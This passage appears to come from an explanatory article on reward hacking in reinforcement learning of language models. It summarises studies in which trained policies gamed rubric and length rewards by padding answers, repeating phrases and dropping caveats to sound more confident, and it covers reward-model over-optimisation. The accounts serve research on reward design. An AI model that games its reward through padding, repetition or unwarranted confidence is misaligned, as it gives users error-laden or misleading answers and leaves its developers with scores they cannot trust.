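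### Rubrics that reward more content

Answers can grow a lot even when nothing in the reward favors longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, each with its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. An AI grader, rather than a reward model, decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

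Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria about what to avoid, such as errors or invented details. If nine of ten equally weighted criteria reward added content, each new point can raise the reward by 0.1, while an irrelevant paragraph usually doesn't lower it.

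During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training, length had a correlation of 0.525 with meeting presence-based criteria and almost no correlation with meeting absence-based ones.

This doesn't prove that the extra text raised the reward. Length and presence-based scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if something else had caused both increases. The absence-based scores barely changed on average, so they had less of a trend in common with length. Still, the explanation is plausible, because an answer can't list more symptoms without using more words.

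This kind of reward has an upper limit, because an answer that meets every criterion gains nothing from more text. The policy was far from that limit when training ended. Its answers were getting longer, as they would under a reward that always favored longer answers, but this reward was for content. Growth alone, even a near tripling in length, therefore can't show whether a reward favors length or content.

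A reward for content doesn't guarantee better answers either. With the more accurate of two graders, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without rubrics preferred the starting policy's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The policy had added relevant content, but also errors and padding that the rubrics hardly penalised.

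### Length rewards designed to rise and fall

If researchers choose the peak themselves, they can see whether training follows it. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models to solve mathematics problems without checking whether the answers were correct. A solution earned 1 point for proper formatting, plus a length reward that depends on x, its length divided by the maximum:

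- 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x is at most p
- 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x is greater than p.

The reward peaks at x = p. By default, p was 0.5 and the maximum length was 3,072 tokens, so the peak was at 1,536 tokens. A solution of 768 tokens gets a reward of 0.75, one of 1,536 gets 1, one of 2,304 gets 0.5, and one of 3,072 gets −1.

When the peak was moved to about 307 tokens (p = 0.1), solutions shrank throughout training. With p = 1, the reward never decreased within the allowed range of lengths, and solutions quickly approached the limit. Xin and colleagues also tried combining a reward for correct answers with one that grew in proportion to length. After 54 steps, 52.9% of solutions were being cut off at the limit. These runs match the predictions for bounded and unbounded preferences and show that a policy can follow a peak when one exists. Because the rewards were simple formulas, the runs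 don't show whether learned reward models have such a peak.

In the default run, solutions became shorter for about 30 steps as the model learned the required format, then became longer. Anyone who looked only at those first steps would have concluded that the reward favoured short solutions. Some models also exploited the length reward by repeating phrases, as expected when padding earns the same reward as reasoning.

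Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for a model trained on correct answers. Accuracy stayed between 55.4% and 57.4% when the peak was moved between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum. As in the length-only experiment on chat answers, a crude reward for length reproduced most of the benefit of a more informative one. But formatting alone gave 51.6%, so most of the gain here didn't depend on length.

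*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a bounded length reward outside mathematics. It compares each response with a human-written one and applies no penalty if the ratio of their lengths falls within a set range. Outside that range, the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, more steeply for short responses than for long ones, up to a maximum. The best range of lengths therefore differs from prompt to prompt, and the reward is flat within it instead of peaking at a single length. Once a response is long enough to incur the maximum penalty, making it longer adds no further penalty. Similarly, if a reward model's curve fell and then levelled off, the reward would not push a policy that had passed the fall back toward shorter responses.

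### What else changes when answers get shorter

Developers who see answers growing often subtract a length penalty from the reward. The runs in which Lamparth and colleagues cut answers from 204 to 170 tokens used the formula

new reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

Four policies were trained at each of three length penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, adding 100 tokens increases the training reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 8 points.

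The higher confidence and lower trivia accuracy mentioned earlier come from the policies with λ = 8. With λ = 0, both measures stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, remained about 61%, which makes a general loss of ability unlikely. The size of the drop in trivia accuracy is uncertain. The average was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

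Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for what happens when a policy can no longer gain reward through length and shifts to other features that the reward model overvalues. Reward models tend to score confident text highly, and hedging takes words, so under a length penalty a policy can gain reward by dropping caveats both because the text sounds more confident and because it is shorter.

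The rise in confidence may also have a simpler explanation. If length and confidence follow a joint bell curve in the starting model, a length penalty moves confidence along the line that relates the two. Suppose answers that are 100 tokens shorter express 0.1 more confidence on average. A penalty that removes 34 tokens would then raise confidence by 0.034, close to the observed rise from 0.80 to 0.84. This could happen even if the reward model gave no credit for confidence, because the policy would only be writing more of the short, confident answers it already produced. In the mathematical example that Lamparth and colleagues use for their main proof, the change in the second feature also depends on its correlation with length in the starting model, not on how much weight the reward model gives it. Scoring confident and hedged versions of the same answers with this reward model would help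 show whether the reward model contributed to the rise.

A length penalty makes it harder to infer the shape of the reward model's own curve. Subtracting a constant amount per token from a reward that rises and levels off produces a peak, as in the earlier example, where it fell at 251 tokens. If answers in a penalised run settle at 170 tokens, that length results from both the reward and the penalty.

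### Quality that falls as training goes on

Over-optimisation also produces a curve that rises and then falls, but the horizontal axis is the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point rather than length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As the divergence increased, a smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell.

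Similarly, in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward from the weaker of their two graders rose almost to the end. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score reached 0.316 by the end.

In over-optimisation, quality falls while the reward model's score continues to rise. A falling length-reward curve means that the score drops as answers get longer. A reward model can have either problem without the other. For example, one that gives higher scores to confident false statements could cause over-optimisation in a policy whose answers are always 200 tokens long.

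A peak in quality over training is easy to mistake for an effect of length, because answers often grow longer as training goes on. Suppose a policy's answers average 200 tokens at the start of training, 400 when quality is highest and 800 at the end. A plot of quality against average length would peak at 400 tokens, even if length did no harm and the reward model always scored longer answers higher. The same caution applies to the peak in accuracy that Nohara and colleagues found across separately trained policies.

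One check is to compare equally long answers to the same prompts from the middle and end of training. If the later answers are worse at every length, the policy has become worse in some way other than writing more. If they are equally good, the drop in average quality came from the shift to longer answers.

Bias substitution also differs from over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied how far the policy moved, whereas Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward and kept the number of training steps the same. Training with their length penalty caused damage within 600 steps, while the same training without the penalty caused none that they could measure.
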